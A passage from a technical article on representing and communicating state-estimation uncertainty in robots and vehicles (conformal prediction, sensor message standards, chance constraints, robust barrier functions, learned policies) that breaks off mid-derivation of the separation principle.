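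**Quantiles** are the values below which a given share of the probability lies. The 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles here are −2.1, 0 and 2.1 metres, which suggest one broad hump. Adding the 45% and 55% quantiles, at −1.4 and 1.4 metres, reveals the gap. Designers can train a network to output quantiles directly, without assuming a Gaussian. But a list of quantiles describes each variable separately, so it doesn't show how, say, errors in position and speed are related.

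**Guaranteed sets** contain the true state as long as every sensor error stays within a stated bound. The simplest is an interval. A zonotope generalises it to several dimensions:

$$Z = \Big\{\, c + \sum_i \xi_i g_i \;:\; -1 \le \xi_i \le 1 \Big\}$$

Here $c$ is the centre and each generator $g_i$ is a direction in which the state may vary, so two generators in a plane give a parallelogram. A linear motion model maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, so prediction takes little computation. A single interval or zonotope that covers both lanes must also cover the line between them. To exclude the line, the sender needs two sets, for example intervals from 0.85 to 2.65 metres on each side of the line.

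Estimators fuse sets of possible states by intersecting them. This doesn't require the sources to be independent, and counting the same set twice does no harm because intersecting a set with itself changes nothing. But a set doesn't show which of its points are likely. If a sensor's error exceeds its assumed bound, the intersection may exclude the true state. When the intersection is empty, the estimator can detect that the sets conflict.

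| Format | Keeps the lanes apart | Numbers for six state variables | Fusing two estimates | If its assumptions fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | No | 6 | Average with guessed weights | Error without warning |
| Mean and covariance | No | 27 | Inverse-variance weighting | Overconfidence |
| Information form | No | 27 | Addition | Overconfidence |
| Two-part mixture | Yes | 56 | Multiply parts, then prune | Loses the true hypothesis |
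| 1,000 particles | Yes | 6,000 | Awkward, as samples rarely coincide | No particle near the truth |
| Five quantiles per variable | Partly | 30 | No simple rule | Wrong coverage |
| Interval | Only as a union | 12 | Intersection | Excludes the truth |
| Zonotope with 12 generators | Only as a union | 78 | Intersection, then enclosure | Excludes the truth |

### Checking the stated uncertainty

Uncertainty is calibrated if it matches the errors that occur, so that 90% regions contain the truth 90% of the time. For a filter, the usual consistency test is the normalised estimation error squared:

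$$\varepsilon = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

Ko and Shafieezadeh used this score on the Lorenz system. For $n$ state variables, it should average $n$. Over 100 independent runs with two state variables, the average should lie between 1.63 and 2.41 in 95% of cases. A higher average means that the filter is overconfident, and a lower one means that it is too cautious. Unlike the innovation test used for fault detection, this test requires the true state, so engineers run it in simulation or with an external tracking system.

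An estimate can pass the test and still be misleading. In the two-lane example, the Gaussian centred on the lane line has the correct variance, so its average score is exactly 1, as expected for one variable. Yet its 50% interval, which extends 1.2 metres to either side of the line, contains the vehicle only 3% of the time. Checking how often intervals at several probability levels contain the vehicle would reveal the problem. Even a calibrated estimator may not be useful, because its regions can be as wide as the road.

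Reporting a covariance that is much too small can do more harm than reporting none. Suppose one estimator has a typical error of 1 metre but reports 0.1, while a second correctly reports 0.5. Inverse-variance weighting gives the first estimator 96% of the weight, so the fused estimate has a typical error of 0.96 metres but a reported error of just under 0.1. A plain average, which ignores the covariances, would have a typical error of 0.56 metres. Inverse-variance weighting with correct covariances would reduce that to 0.45.

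The false confidence can also make a gate reject correct readings later, as it did on the wet floor. A receiver that gets no covariance can at least assume a cautious default.

### Split conformal prediction

A Kalman filter's covariance is only as good as the models behind it, and many neural networks report no usable uncertainty at all. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, instead derives the margin of error from mistakes the system has actually made. The split version works with any trained model:

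1. Set aside situations that the model did not see in training and for which the true answer is available, here 99 of them.
2. Run the model on each one and record the size of its error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Pick the error at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, where $N$ is the number of errors and $\epsilon$ the accepted miss rate. With 99 errors and a 90% target, this is the 90th smallest.
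5. Attach that error as a radius to every new estimate.

If the 90th smallest of 99 old errors is 0.6 metres, the system reports each new position as accurate to within 0.6 metres. If nothing distinguishes the next error from the old ones, it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 are sorted by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so of being no more than 0.6 metres.

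The argument works without Gaussian errors or a correct model, but it requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally probable. Independent samples from one distribution meet this condition. It fails if, for example, 99 of the errors come from consecutive video frames and the last comes from a frame of another street.

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average. For a 90% target, a single set of 99 calibration errors typically gives coverage between about 83% and 95%. The average can also hide differences between situations. A car that spends 80% of its time in daylight with 97.5% coverage and 20% at night with 60% coverage meets the 90% target overall. With fewer than nine calibration errors, a 90% target gives an infinite radius.

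The choice of format still matters with conformal prediction. If the model outputs the lane line as its estimate, the radius is 2.1 metres and the region covers both lanes and everything between them. If the model outputs both hypotheses and the error is the distance to the nearer one, the radius is 0.49 metres around each lane centre. The guarantee is the same, but the total width is less than half. Choosing a good error measure takes some skill, and *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) proposes learning the measure from context.

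### When the policy changes what the robot sees

A robot's own behaviour can break exchangeability. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) studied a four-legged robot crossing a room full of chairs. A pre-trained network draws a three-dimensional box around each chair, and a planner steers around the boxes. Calibration uses recorded errors to enlarge the boxes, so the planner picks different paths and the robot sees the chairs from new angles and distances. The errors were recorded from the old views and may no longer be representative.

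They solved this by calibrating on whole rooms instead of individual images. For each calibration room, they found the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes cover every chair from every viewpoint, and counted it as the room's single error. A new path then doesn't change the error, because the worst viewpoint already determines it. In practice, "every viewpoint" means a fixed set of sampled positions that the planner must keep to.

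Because a calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance, they also calibrated slightly above the target, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of possible sets. With 400 rooms and a target of 85%, this means calibrating at roughly 89%.

For 85% safety, the method moved each side of each box outwards by 0.73 metres, so a chair half a metre wide became an obstacle almost two metres wide. Calibrating on the average over viewpoints gave a margin of only 0.02 metres. Dixit and colleagues compared the two margins on a real robot in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs in a room 8 metres square. The robot stayed safe in 90% of trials with the worst-case margin of 0.73 metres. With the averaged margin, it mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

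The robot could still get through because the software intersects the enlarged boxes from successive views, as a set-based estimator would. The occupied region shrinks within a few steps, and path lengths were comparable to those with the averaged margin. Intersecting the boxes is sound only because the guarantee covers all viewpoints in a room at once. If each view had a separate 90% guarantee and the errors were independent, the intersection of ten boxes would contain the whole chair only 35% of the time.

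The comparison is strong evidence that averaging over viewpoints is unsafe, but weaker evidence for the 85% figure, since 27 safe trials out of 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 98%. The calibration also took place in simulation, so the formal guarantee depends on the simulated rooms resembling the real one. In 100 new simulated rooms the robot had no collisions, but it reached its goal slightly less often than it did with less cautious methods.

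Unlike chairs, people and other cars react to the robot. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) call this an endogenous distribution shift. If a robot keeps a wider margin, pedestrians may step in front of it more readily, which makes their movements harder to predict, so the robot needs an even wider margin. Binny and Dixit therefore alternate between calibrating and updating the controller, and give conditions under which the process converges.

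Repeated calibration settles only under certain conditions. For example, it settles at 1 metre if the required margin is 0.5 metres plus half the current margin, but never settles if the required margin is 0.5 metres plus the whole current margin. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) combines such updates with an adversarially robust form of conformal prediction. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) extends the approach to two standard kinds of controller, one designed to avoid unsafe states and the other to reach a goal stably.

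Another approach is to widen the margin in advance to allow for changing conditions. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes how to do this if the new distribution stays within a known distance of the calibration data. If the shift is at most 0.05 in total variation, a common distance measure, coverage falls by at most five percentage points, so a designer who wants 90% coverage calibrates at 95% and uses the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. If the shift could reach 0.1, the designer must calibrate at 100%, and the radius becomes infinite. The bound is hard to know, since engineers rarely have data from conditions they did not anticipate. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, combine robust conformal prediction with generative models of the environment.

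A robot can also use its camera to judge which calibration data apply. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) adjusts a Gaussian prediction of the robot's next state based on its speed, its action and what it sees. Without testing every icy road, a robot could learn this way that driving fast on ice is unpredictable. The method needs no calibration data from the new environment, but it needs data from places that look similar. It would presumably fail on black ice that looks like wet asphalt.

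### What real messages contain

Engineers usually build on existing message formats. Many research robots use ROS, an open-source robotics framework whose *PoseWithCovariance* message contains a position and orientation plus a 6×6 covariance matrix. Cars and roadside units can share what they detect through the European Collective Perception Message, which the standards body ETSI specifies in *Collective Perception Service* (2023).

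ISO 23150 covers the data that sensors in a car send to the fusion unit. A new multi-part edition replaced the 2023 version in June 2026, beginning with ISO's *General information and principles* (2026). AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, turned an earlier edition into software definitions in its *Specification of Sensor Interfaces* (2023). The Open Simulation Interface (OSI) is used for simulation and began as an interface compliant with ISO 23150, according to ASAM (2024), which maintains it.

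| | ROS pose with covariance | Collective Perception Message | AUTOSAR, after ISO 23150 | OSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position uncertainty | Full covariance | 95% bound per component, optional correlations | Position error | Root-mean-square error per field |
| Time | None | Reference time plus an offset per object | Timestamp per observation | Sending time and last measurement time |
| Reference frame | None | East-north-up, centred on the sender | Vehicle axes and sensor pose | Virtual sensor axes |
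| Validity | None | Quality per object, confidence per region | Observation status, sensor health | Measured or predicted, sensor availability |
| One object in either of two lanes | No | No | No | No |

The ROS message describes position uncertainty most completely but includes the least other information. A stamped version adds the time and the name of the reference frame, but neither version has a validity flag. If a programmer forgets to fill in the covariance, the message contains 36 zeros, which taken literally mean that the pose is known perfectly. ROS's message for inertial sensors avoids this problem by defining all zeros as "covariance unknown" and a first entry of −1 as "no estimate". The pose message has no such rule. A community extension, ROS's *WeightedPoseWithCovariance*, adds a weight between 0 and 1, so a list of two such messages could represent the two lanes.

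The Collective Perception Message can describe up to 13 components of an object's motion and orientation. Only the position is required, but every component the sender includes must come with a 95% confidence value. For a Gaussian error, the receiver must divide this value by 1.96 to get the standard deviation. If it treats the confidence value itself as the standard deviation, it will give the estimate about a quarter of the proper weight. The timestamp of a fused estimate must be the time for which the sender predicted the state, which lets the receiver correct for the delay.

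ETSI also defines a quality score from 0 to 15 for each object. It is a weighted average of three ratings, based on the object's age, the detector's recent confidence and its recent success in detecting the object. The age rating reaches its maximum after 1.5 seconds. A reflection that the radar tracks steadily can therefore score as well as a real car. The score also isn't a probability, so nobody can test whether it is calibrated.

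The message is better at describing what the sender cannot see. It can give a confidence for each region of space, covering both objects and empty areas, and mark that this confidence does not apply behind an obstacle. The receiver then traces rays from the sensor past each object to find the hidden areas. This information is necessary because the message may omit objects the sender has detected, so the road may not be clear even where no object is listed. The new edition of ISO's *Object level interfaces* (2026) also includes an interface for free space.

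AUTOSAR's specification requires developers to fix the set of signals at design time, and none may disappear while the car is running. This makes the software easier to verify, but a sensor that temporarily cannot measure something still has to send a value and needs a reliable way to mark it as invalid. The observation status, as printed in the draft definition, is not reliable because "unknown" and "observed in the current cycle" have the same code, 0x00, and "other" shares 0x01 with "not observed". A receiver that follows the text literally cannot tell an observed object from one with unknown status. AUTOSAR also defines separate messages for sensor health, including blockage, defects and a reduced field of view.

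The Open Simulation Interface (OSI) comes closest to expressing alternatives. Each moving object can have a list of candidates with probabilities, such as 60% pedestrian and 40% cyclist. But OSI's *osi3::DetectedMovingObject Struct Reference* requires all candidates to share the same position, so the list can't represent an object that may be in either of two lanes. OSI also gives an error for each field but no correlations between fields. A header common to all detections, described in OSI's *osi3::DetectedItemHeader Struct Reference*, adds the probability that the object exists and whether the sensor measured or only predicted it. OSI bases this probability on the present alone, whereas ETSI's quality score depends on the object's history, so converting one into the other would be misleading.

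Open Simulation Interface (OSI) handles time well because its *osi3::SensorData Struct Reference* separates the time a message becomes available from the time of the last measurement. It also includes the error in the sensor's mounting position. ASAM's *osi3::SensorDetectionHeader Struct Reference* (2022) lists separate codes for available, reduced, unavailable, blind, invalid and unknown data.

In all four formats, a sender could describe the two-lane case as two separate objects. The receiver would then treat both lanes as blocked, because no standard field marks the two entries as alternatives. This mistake is safe when a car is deciding whether to brake, but a car choosing which lane to move into would miss that one of them is free.

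### A minimal message

The following illustrative message describes the vehicle in the two-lane example, with distances in metres. It is not part of any standard.

```
valid_at:       12:00:05.200
sent_at:        12:00:05.230
frame:          x forward from own front bumper,
                y to the left of the lane line
sources:        front radar, lane map

object:         17
exists:         0.98
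last_measured:  12:00:05.150

position:       status = estimated
  either        weight 0.5, mean (80.0,  1.75)
                covariance [0.25 0; 0 0.09]
  or            weight 0.5, mean (80.0, -1.75)
                covariance [0.25 0; 0 0.09]
  radius_90     0.9 around the nearer mean
  calibrated_on 99 separate drives, dry, daylight

speed:          status = unknown, no value
region x > 85:  status = not observed
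```

The two positions belong to one object, so the receiver cannot mistake them for two vehicles. Their weights apply only if the object exists, and its existence has a separate probability. The list of sources helps the receiver avoid counting the same radar twice, and the calibration entry shows that the 90% radius may not hold at night or in rain.

A format should record "unknown" as a status, not as a number. A speed of zero would mean that the vehicle has stopped, and a zero covariance would mean perfect knowledge. A draft in ETSI's public repository encodes an unknown object confidence as 0, while 1 means one percent. Software that ignores the special meaning of 0 would treat an object with unknown confidence as almost certainly absent.

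The message also distinguishes a missing value from a missing margin of error. If the estimator has a speed but no reliable variance, it should send the speed with the status "uncertainty unknown" so that the receiver can apply a cautious default. The space beyond 85 metres needs its own entry because the message has no object there to attach a status to. Without that entry, a policy might treat the hidden stretch of road as empty.

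## How a policy can use the reported uncertainty

The simplest policy ignores the margin of error and acts on the best estimate as if it were the true state. This works well if errors are small, or if errors in either direction are about equally harmful. Near an obstacle, though, stopping a metre too late causes a crash, which is far worse than the negligible harm of stopping a metre too early.

### Safety margins and chance constraints

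Suppose a car's estimator puts a stationary obstacle 20 metres ahead, and the car can brake at 6 m/s². If we ignore reaction time, the car needs $v^2/12$ metres to stop from speed $v$, so it can stop within 20 metres from at most 15.5 m/s. But if the estimator errs equally often in both directions, the true gap is shorter than 20 metres half the time. If the true gap is 18 metres, a car that starts braking at 15.5 m/s hits the obstacle at 4.9 m/s.

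A chance constraint limits the probability of breaking a requirement. Here the car must be able to stop within the true gap with 99% probability. A Gaussian variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean only 1% of the time, so for an estimated gap $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ the highest permitted speed is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{2 \times 6 \times (\mu - 2.33\,\sigma)}$$

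| Standard deviation | Gap the policy plans for | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 20.0 m | 15.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 15.3 m | 13.6 m/s |
| 4 m | 10.7 m | 11.3 m/s |
| 8.6 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

The car gives up the right amount of speed only if the reported uncertainty is accurate. If the estimator reports a standard deviation of 2 metres but the true figure is 4, the car will fail to stop in time in 12% of cases instead of 1%. If it reports 4 metres and the true figure is 2, the car gives up 2.2 m/s to reduce a 1% risk to about two in a million. A constant bias also raises the risk, to 20% if the estimate is always 3 metres too long, even when the reported standard deviation of 2 metres is correct.

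The margin also depends on the Gaussian assumption. If the policy has only the mean and variance, it must allow for the worst distribution that fits them, which requires a margin of 9.95 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, the car could then drive at only 1.1 m/s. A conformal radius is often more practical because it is calculated from recorded errors.

Risk also accumulates over a drive. Ten independent decisions with a 1% risk each have a combined risk of almost 10%. To keep the total at 1%, the designer can allow each decision 0.1%, which widens the margin to 3.09 standard deviations and lowers the speed from 13.6 to 12.9 m/s.

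Controllers that plan a whole trajectory can apply such margins at every predicted step, a technique called constraint tightening. Trisovic and colleagues used a different method for their vision-based racing car because perception errors are hard to bound. Their network receives markers for which parts of the track ahead are visible, but no error estimates. It learns to adjust the controller's cost settings by imitating a controller with perfect information. This avoids relying on an error bound that may be wrong, but the designer can no longer specify a safety level such as 99%.

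### Planning over beliefs

The car can also act to reduce its uncertainty, which a fixed safety margin doesn't take into account. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 metres, and a better view would give an independent reading with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Fusing the two reduces the standard deviation to 1.8 metres. If the new reading also puts the gap at 20 metres, the permitted speed rises from 11.3 to 13.8 m/s. Belief-space planning accounts for this by predicting how each action would change the belief as well as the state. For example, the navigation system *UNSEEN* (2026) includes its estimated uncertainty in obstacle avoidance and favours paths that keep informative parts of the scene in view.

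Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, developed a simplified form of belief-space planning for household robots that use a vision-language model to interpret camera images. Their planner works in four steps:

1. Ask the model about each relevant fact, such as whether the robot is holding the book, and read off the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false". If "not enough evidence" is the likeliest answer, use 0.5.
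2. Combine these probabilities with those from earlier images.
3. Collect the most probable states of the room until their total probability reaches a threshold.
4. Find one plan that works in all of these states.

If the bowl might be inside a closed cabinet, the robot opens the cabinet first, and the plan succeeds wherever the bowl is. The table shows the percentage of simulated tasks completed with GPT-4.1 as the vision-language model. Harder tasks require more actions.

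| Method | Simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the plan itself | 20.0 | 7.1 | 33.3 |
| Planner receives one state | 40.0 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| Planner receives a belief | 86.7 | 57.1 | 66.7 |

The improvement is large, but the percentages suggest small samples, perhaps 15, 14 and 9 trials. The belief also accumulates evidence across images, so memory may account for some of the gain. On medium and hard tasks, the first plan was valid no more often than with a single state, which fits this explanation.

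Azran and colleagues proved that the planner's set of states includes the true state if the belief's errors, added up over all facts, stay below the probability threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and 95% confidence in the true value of each fact, ten facts meet this condition (total error 0.5), but twenty do not (total error 1.0).

The method of combining images is also prone to double counting. Ten nearly identical views that each give a 70% probability that the robot is holding the book would raise the belief to 99.98%. If a radio behind the gripper misleads the model, looking again from the same place makes the estimate worse.

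### Safety filters that allow for estimation error

A safety filter checks the action that a policy proposes and changes it only if necessary. Many such filters use a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive when the state $x$ is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter chooses the action $u$ closest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which $h$ changes, where $L_f h$ is the part due to the system's own motion and $L_g h\,u$ is the part due to the action. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and is zero at the boundary. The system can therefore approach the boundary only more and more slowly, and it cannot cross.

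For the braking car, a suitable $h$ is the spare distance, the gap minus $v^2/12$. With a gap of 20 metres and a speed of 13 m/s, the car has 5.9 metres to spare. If $\alpha$ lets the spare distance shrink by at most its current value per second, the car must brake at 3.3 m/s² or more.

The guarantee assumes that the filter knows the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, removed this assumption by adding an error term. The filter evaluates the condition at the estimate $\hat x$ and requires

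$$L_f h(\hat x) + L_g h(\hat x)\,u - \epsilon(y)\big(\ell_f + \ell_\alpha + \ell_g \lVert u\rVert\big) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat x))$$

Here $\epsilon(y)$ is the largest possible estimation error given the measurement $y$. The constants $\ell_f$, $\ell_\alpha$ and $\ell_g$ bound how fast $L_f h$, $\alpha(h)$ and $L_g h$ can change with the state. The extra term is therefore at least as large as the amount by which an estimation error could make an action look safer than it is. It grows with the size of the action because the error may also affect the predicted response to a command.

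In the braking example, suppose the speed is known exactly and the gap estimate is wrong by at most 2 metres. The extra term then subtracts 2 metres from the spare distance, which raises the minimum braking from 3.3 to 4.2 m/s². A possible error of 8 metres would raise it to 7.0 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver.

Dean and colleagues calculate how accurate the estimate must be for a safe action to exist. Designers often add a slack variable, which lets the controller violate the safety condition, at a high penalty, when no action can meet it. The controller then keeps running, but without the original safety guarantee.

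The method's main weakness is that it needs a known bound on the error. Gaussian errors have no upper limit, so a designer who starts from a covariance must choose a cut-off, and the guarantee no longer holds when an error exceeds that cut-off. The theory also assumes that each measurement determines the whole state, so it does not cover Kalman filters and other estimators that need several measurements.

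The experiments used a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. In one test, the measured pitch was always 0.2 too low (presumably radians, so about 11 degrees). The Segway left the safe region with an ordinary filter and stayed inside it with the robust one.

A second test estimated position and pitch from camera images, using a model trained on 800 labelled examples. Again, only the robust filter kept the Segway safe. The largest estimation error in that run was 0.201, just above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the guarantee did not strictly apply. Each test shows only one trajectory per filter, so the results illustrate the method but give little evidence about its reliability. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) later used the robust barrier function as one part of a longer estimation and control pipeline.

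### Perception errors that feed on themselves

An error bound measured on training data may not hold once the controller is running. A perception error moves the vehicle toward states unlike those in the training data. Perception is less accurate there, and the larger error moves the vehicle further away. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) derived conditions under which these errors stay bounded for a system with known linear dynamics.

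Let $e$ be the largest perception error and $m$ the largest distance from the training data. Two inequalities describe the loop:

$$e \le R_0 + S\,m, \qquad m \le D + \Phi\,e$$

$R_0$ is the error at the training points, and $S$ is how fast the error grows with distance from them. $D$ is how far the vehicle would stray from the data if perception were perfect. The controller determines $\Phi$, the most that each metre of perception error can add to that distance. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

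$$e \le \frac{R_0 + S D}{1 - S\Phi} \qquad \text{if } S\Phi < 1$$

For example, if $R_0$ = 0.1 m, $D$ = 0.2 m and $S$ = 0.5, the error stays below 0.4 m when $\Phi$ = 1. A more sensitive controller with $\Phi$ = 1.8 raises the limit to 2 m, and at $\Phi$ = 2 there is no limit. For the limit to hold, the vehicle must also stay within the region where the estimate of $S$ is valid. A designer can reduce $\Phi$ by making the controller respond less strongly to measurements, but it will then follow the planned path less closely.

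Dean and colleagues compared controllers designed with the robustness condition to standard controllers, using dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA and a simplified vehicle model. One perception system was a neural network trained on about 30,000 images, and another matched each image to a database of about 200 known views. In 200 runs, the controllers designed with the condition stayed near the training data, while the standard controllers drifted away until perception failed. One standard design combined a Kalman filter with an optimal linear controller, so an explicit estimator was not enough to prevent the failure. The filter assumed random noise, but the actual errors depended on the vehicle's position.

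Acting on the best estimate can still work if perception is accurate everywhere. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) proves that the performance lost by doing so shrinks towards zero with more training data, provided the data densely cover the whole operating region. A low average error is not enough. In the paper's counterexample, perception is perfect throughout the operating region except at a single position, which it reports as zero. An unstable system that lands there receives the wrong correction, leaves the region and never returns.

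Dense coverage requires a lot of data. The bound on lost performance shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(p+4)}$ for $T$ samples and $p$ measured state variables. Halving the bound takes 64 times as much data for a position in the plane ($p = 2$) and 1,024 times as much for a full position and orientation in three dimensions ($p = 6$). The approach is therefore most practical for problems with few measured variables.

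### Learned policies that receive the uncertainty

A designer can also give the uncertainty to a policy and let training determine how the policy responds to it. But according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), policies trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from rewards, more often summarise the history of measurements directly, for example with a recurrent network.

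In *Massive Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active SLAM*, Arce Llobera, Placed and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated wheeled robot to explore unknown buildings while mapping them. Its policy received 128 lidar distances, the robot's heading and one number for the uncertainty of its position. The reward also penalised high uncertainty. The baseline policy was trained without uncertainty in its inputs or its reward.

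In the environment where the baseline did worst, the uncertainty-aware policy collided in 11% of runs, down from the baseline's 24%, but it also visited 14% fewer new areas. In another, collisions fell from 3% to 1%, which could be chance in 100 runs. Neither policy collided in the third. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty input, because the rewards also differed. Only the uncertainty-aware policy's reward is described as having a term that discouraged driving close to walls, which might have prevented some collisions by itself.

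The reported uncertainty also lagged behind the true error, rising only after the robot was lost. Arce Llobera and colleagues gave the policy a memory so that it could detect whether the uncertainty was growing. They also warn that replacing the estimator can destabilise a trained policy, since two estimators may give different uncertainty values for the same situation. To address this, they blend the new signal in gradually during further training.

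Luis, Bottero and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024). They built a Kalman filter into the policy network and trained the whole network to maximize reward. The filter's state was a set of learned numbers without physical units. The baselines used other kinds of memory in the same overall architecture.

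The clearest result came from a task that resembles deciding whether to brake now or take another measurement. The agent had to determine whether a hidden average was above or below zero and could request as many noisy readings as it liked, though some versions penalized requests. The policy with the Kalman filter performed best among those with a learned memory because it requested more readings when the evidence was unclear. Within the training range, it matched a policy given the exact Bayesian mean and standard deviation. When readings were noisier than in training, it did worse than that policy but still beat the other learned ones.

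The results on other tasks were more mixed. The table gives average scores on four memory tasks, where higher is better. The basic network has the same structure as the Kalman version but no correction step, and the GRU is a standard recurrent network.

| Task | Basic network | With Kalman filter | GRU | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, noisy | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Swinging up a pendulum, noisy | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
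| Choosing among uncertain payoffs | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Minesweeper | −0.31 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

In these experiments the policy received only the filter's mean. When Luis and colleagues also gave it the covariance, the overall results on nine noisy control tasks got worse. The benefit therefore came from using uncertainty inside the filter to weight measurements, rather than from reporting it to the policy. Reporting it may not have helped because the noise level was constant within each task, so the covariance added little information.

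An ordinary Kalman filter's covariance does not depend on the measured values, so a policy trained only with fully working sensors sees nearly the same reported uncertainty at every step and learns to ignore it. When a sensor later fails and the uncertainty rises, the policy has no learned response. Training needs to include sensor failures and varying noise. A simple way to test whether the policy uses the reported uncertainty is to change only that input and see whether the action changes.

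Even an uncertainty field that varies may not contribute much. In *Spatial Belief Tracking with Offline Vision-Language Distillation for Active Geo-Localization* (2026), a policy searches an area for a place shown in a photograph or described in words. It still succeeded in 75 to 76% of searches without its uncertainty map and the reward for reducing uncertainty. In *DUGM-R* (2026), by contrast, a navigation policy in a simulated hospital with moving obstacles did better with a map that included uncertainty than with a deterministic map of the same kind.

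### Language-model planners

A typical vision-language-action model has no input for a covariance. A planner based on a language model can read one as text, but may not act on it sensibly. The closest evidence concerns uncertain instructions rather than uncertain positions. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) studies whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask a question or refuse. In earlier studies it reviews, telling a language model how serious errors would be either barely changed how often it declined to answer, or moved that rate in the right direction but left it far from the optimum.

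CATWAY takes this decision away from the language model. It estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and a fixed rule then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, asking about it costs 2, and asking about a clear one costs 1. If an instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should act only when

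$$20(1-p) < p + 2(1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 18/19 \approx 94.7\%$$

where $p$ is the probability that it is clear. With three small language models, this rule had an average cost of 0.28 per household instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included a prompt that stated the costs. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. After transfer to new kinds of robot without refitting, it was significantly cheaper in only 9 of 18 comparisons, though never significantly more expensive.

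In *TAMPAgent* (2026), a language model proposes what a robot arm should do, and conventional tools check numerical constraints before the arm moves. In *D-World* (2026), the planner itself weighs both the estimator's reported uncertainties and simulations of each candidate action. It also outputs a confidence estimate that the action will work, but a low value does not stop the robot.

None of these studies directly tests whether a language model responds correctly to a stated margin of error. Researchers could test this with the braking example by keeping the estimated gap at 20 metres, raising the stated standard deviation from 2 to 4 metres, and checking whether the planner lowers its speed by about the right amount.

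### Freezing

A policy that accounts for uncertainty may stop moving altogether. At 99% confidence, the braking car has to stand still once the standard deviation reaches 8.6 metres. In CATWAY's experiments, a simpler version that estimated probabilities only from a vote among ten sampled answers failed in a similar way. The votes were often unanimous, so many instructions received the same probability. If that probability is 93%, just below the required 94.7%, the robot acts on none of them. For two of the six model configurations, the vote-only version carried out none of the clear instructions.

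In crowds, a robot can also freeze because it models people wrongly. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause showed in 2010 that a robot may find every path unsafe if it predicts each pedestrian separately and ignores that people make room for one another. More accurate sensors would not solve this, because the error is in the prediction.

Several methods reduce freezing without ignoring the uncertainty. A belief-space planner can creep forward for a better view if doing so is safe. Puthumanaillam, Padrao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robot Navigation Policies with Task-Specific Uncertainty Managements*, train policies with a map of how much uncertainty is acceptable in each place, so that a robot can tolerate more uncertainty in open space than near obstacles. *DUGM-R* switches to a separate recovery policy when it predicts that continuing would probably lead to a collision.

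A designer can also lower the required confidence when no plan meets it, as Azran and colleagues suggest. This gets the robot moving again but adds risk when the robot's estimate of its surroundings is least certain. That may be reasonable for a household robot looking for a bowl. For the braking car, with a standard deviation of 4 metres, lowering the required confidence from 99% to 90% would raise the permitted speed from 11.3 to 13.4 m/s and make a failure to stop in time ten times as likely.

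## What separating estimation from control costs in theory

Control theorists proved in the 1960s that, for one class of problems, a policy that receives only a state estimate can perform as well as one that receives all the sensor data, even though it has less information. Their argument also helps identify where performance is lost in other problems. It is little help in judging robustness, because an optimal controller can still fail when its model is off by 1%.

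### The separation principle

The principle applies to linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problems. The system follows the linear model with Gaussian noise that the Kalman filter assumes, and the controller has to minimise the long-run average of a quadratic cost:

$$x_t^\top W_x\, x_t + u_t^\top W_u\, u_t$$

The matrix $W_x$ penalises deviations of the state from its target of zero, and $W_u$ penalises large commands. The best controller is $u_t = -L\mu_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the Kalman filter's estimate and $L$ is the gain that would be best if the state were known exactly. One engineer can therefore compute $L$ without knowing anything about the sensors, another can design the filter without knowing $W_x$ or $W_u$, and the combination is still optimal.

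To see why, split the state into the estimate and its error, $x_t = \mu_t + e_t$. The estimate is the mean of the belief, so the error is uncorrelated with it, and the expected cost of the state splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_t^\top W_x x_t] = \mathbb{E}[\mu_t^\top W_x \mu_t] + \operatorname{tr}(W_x\Sigma_t)$$

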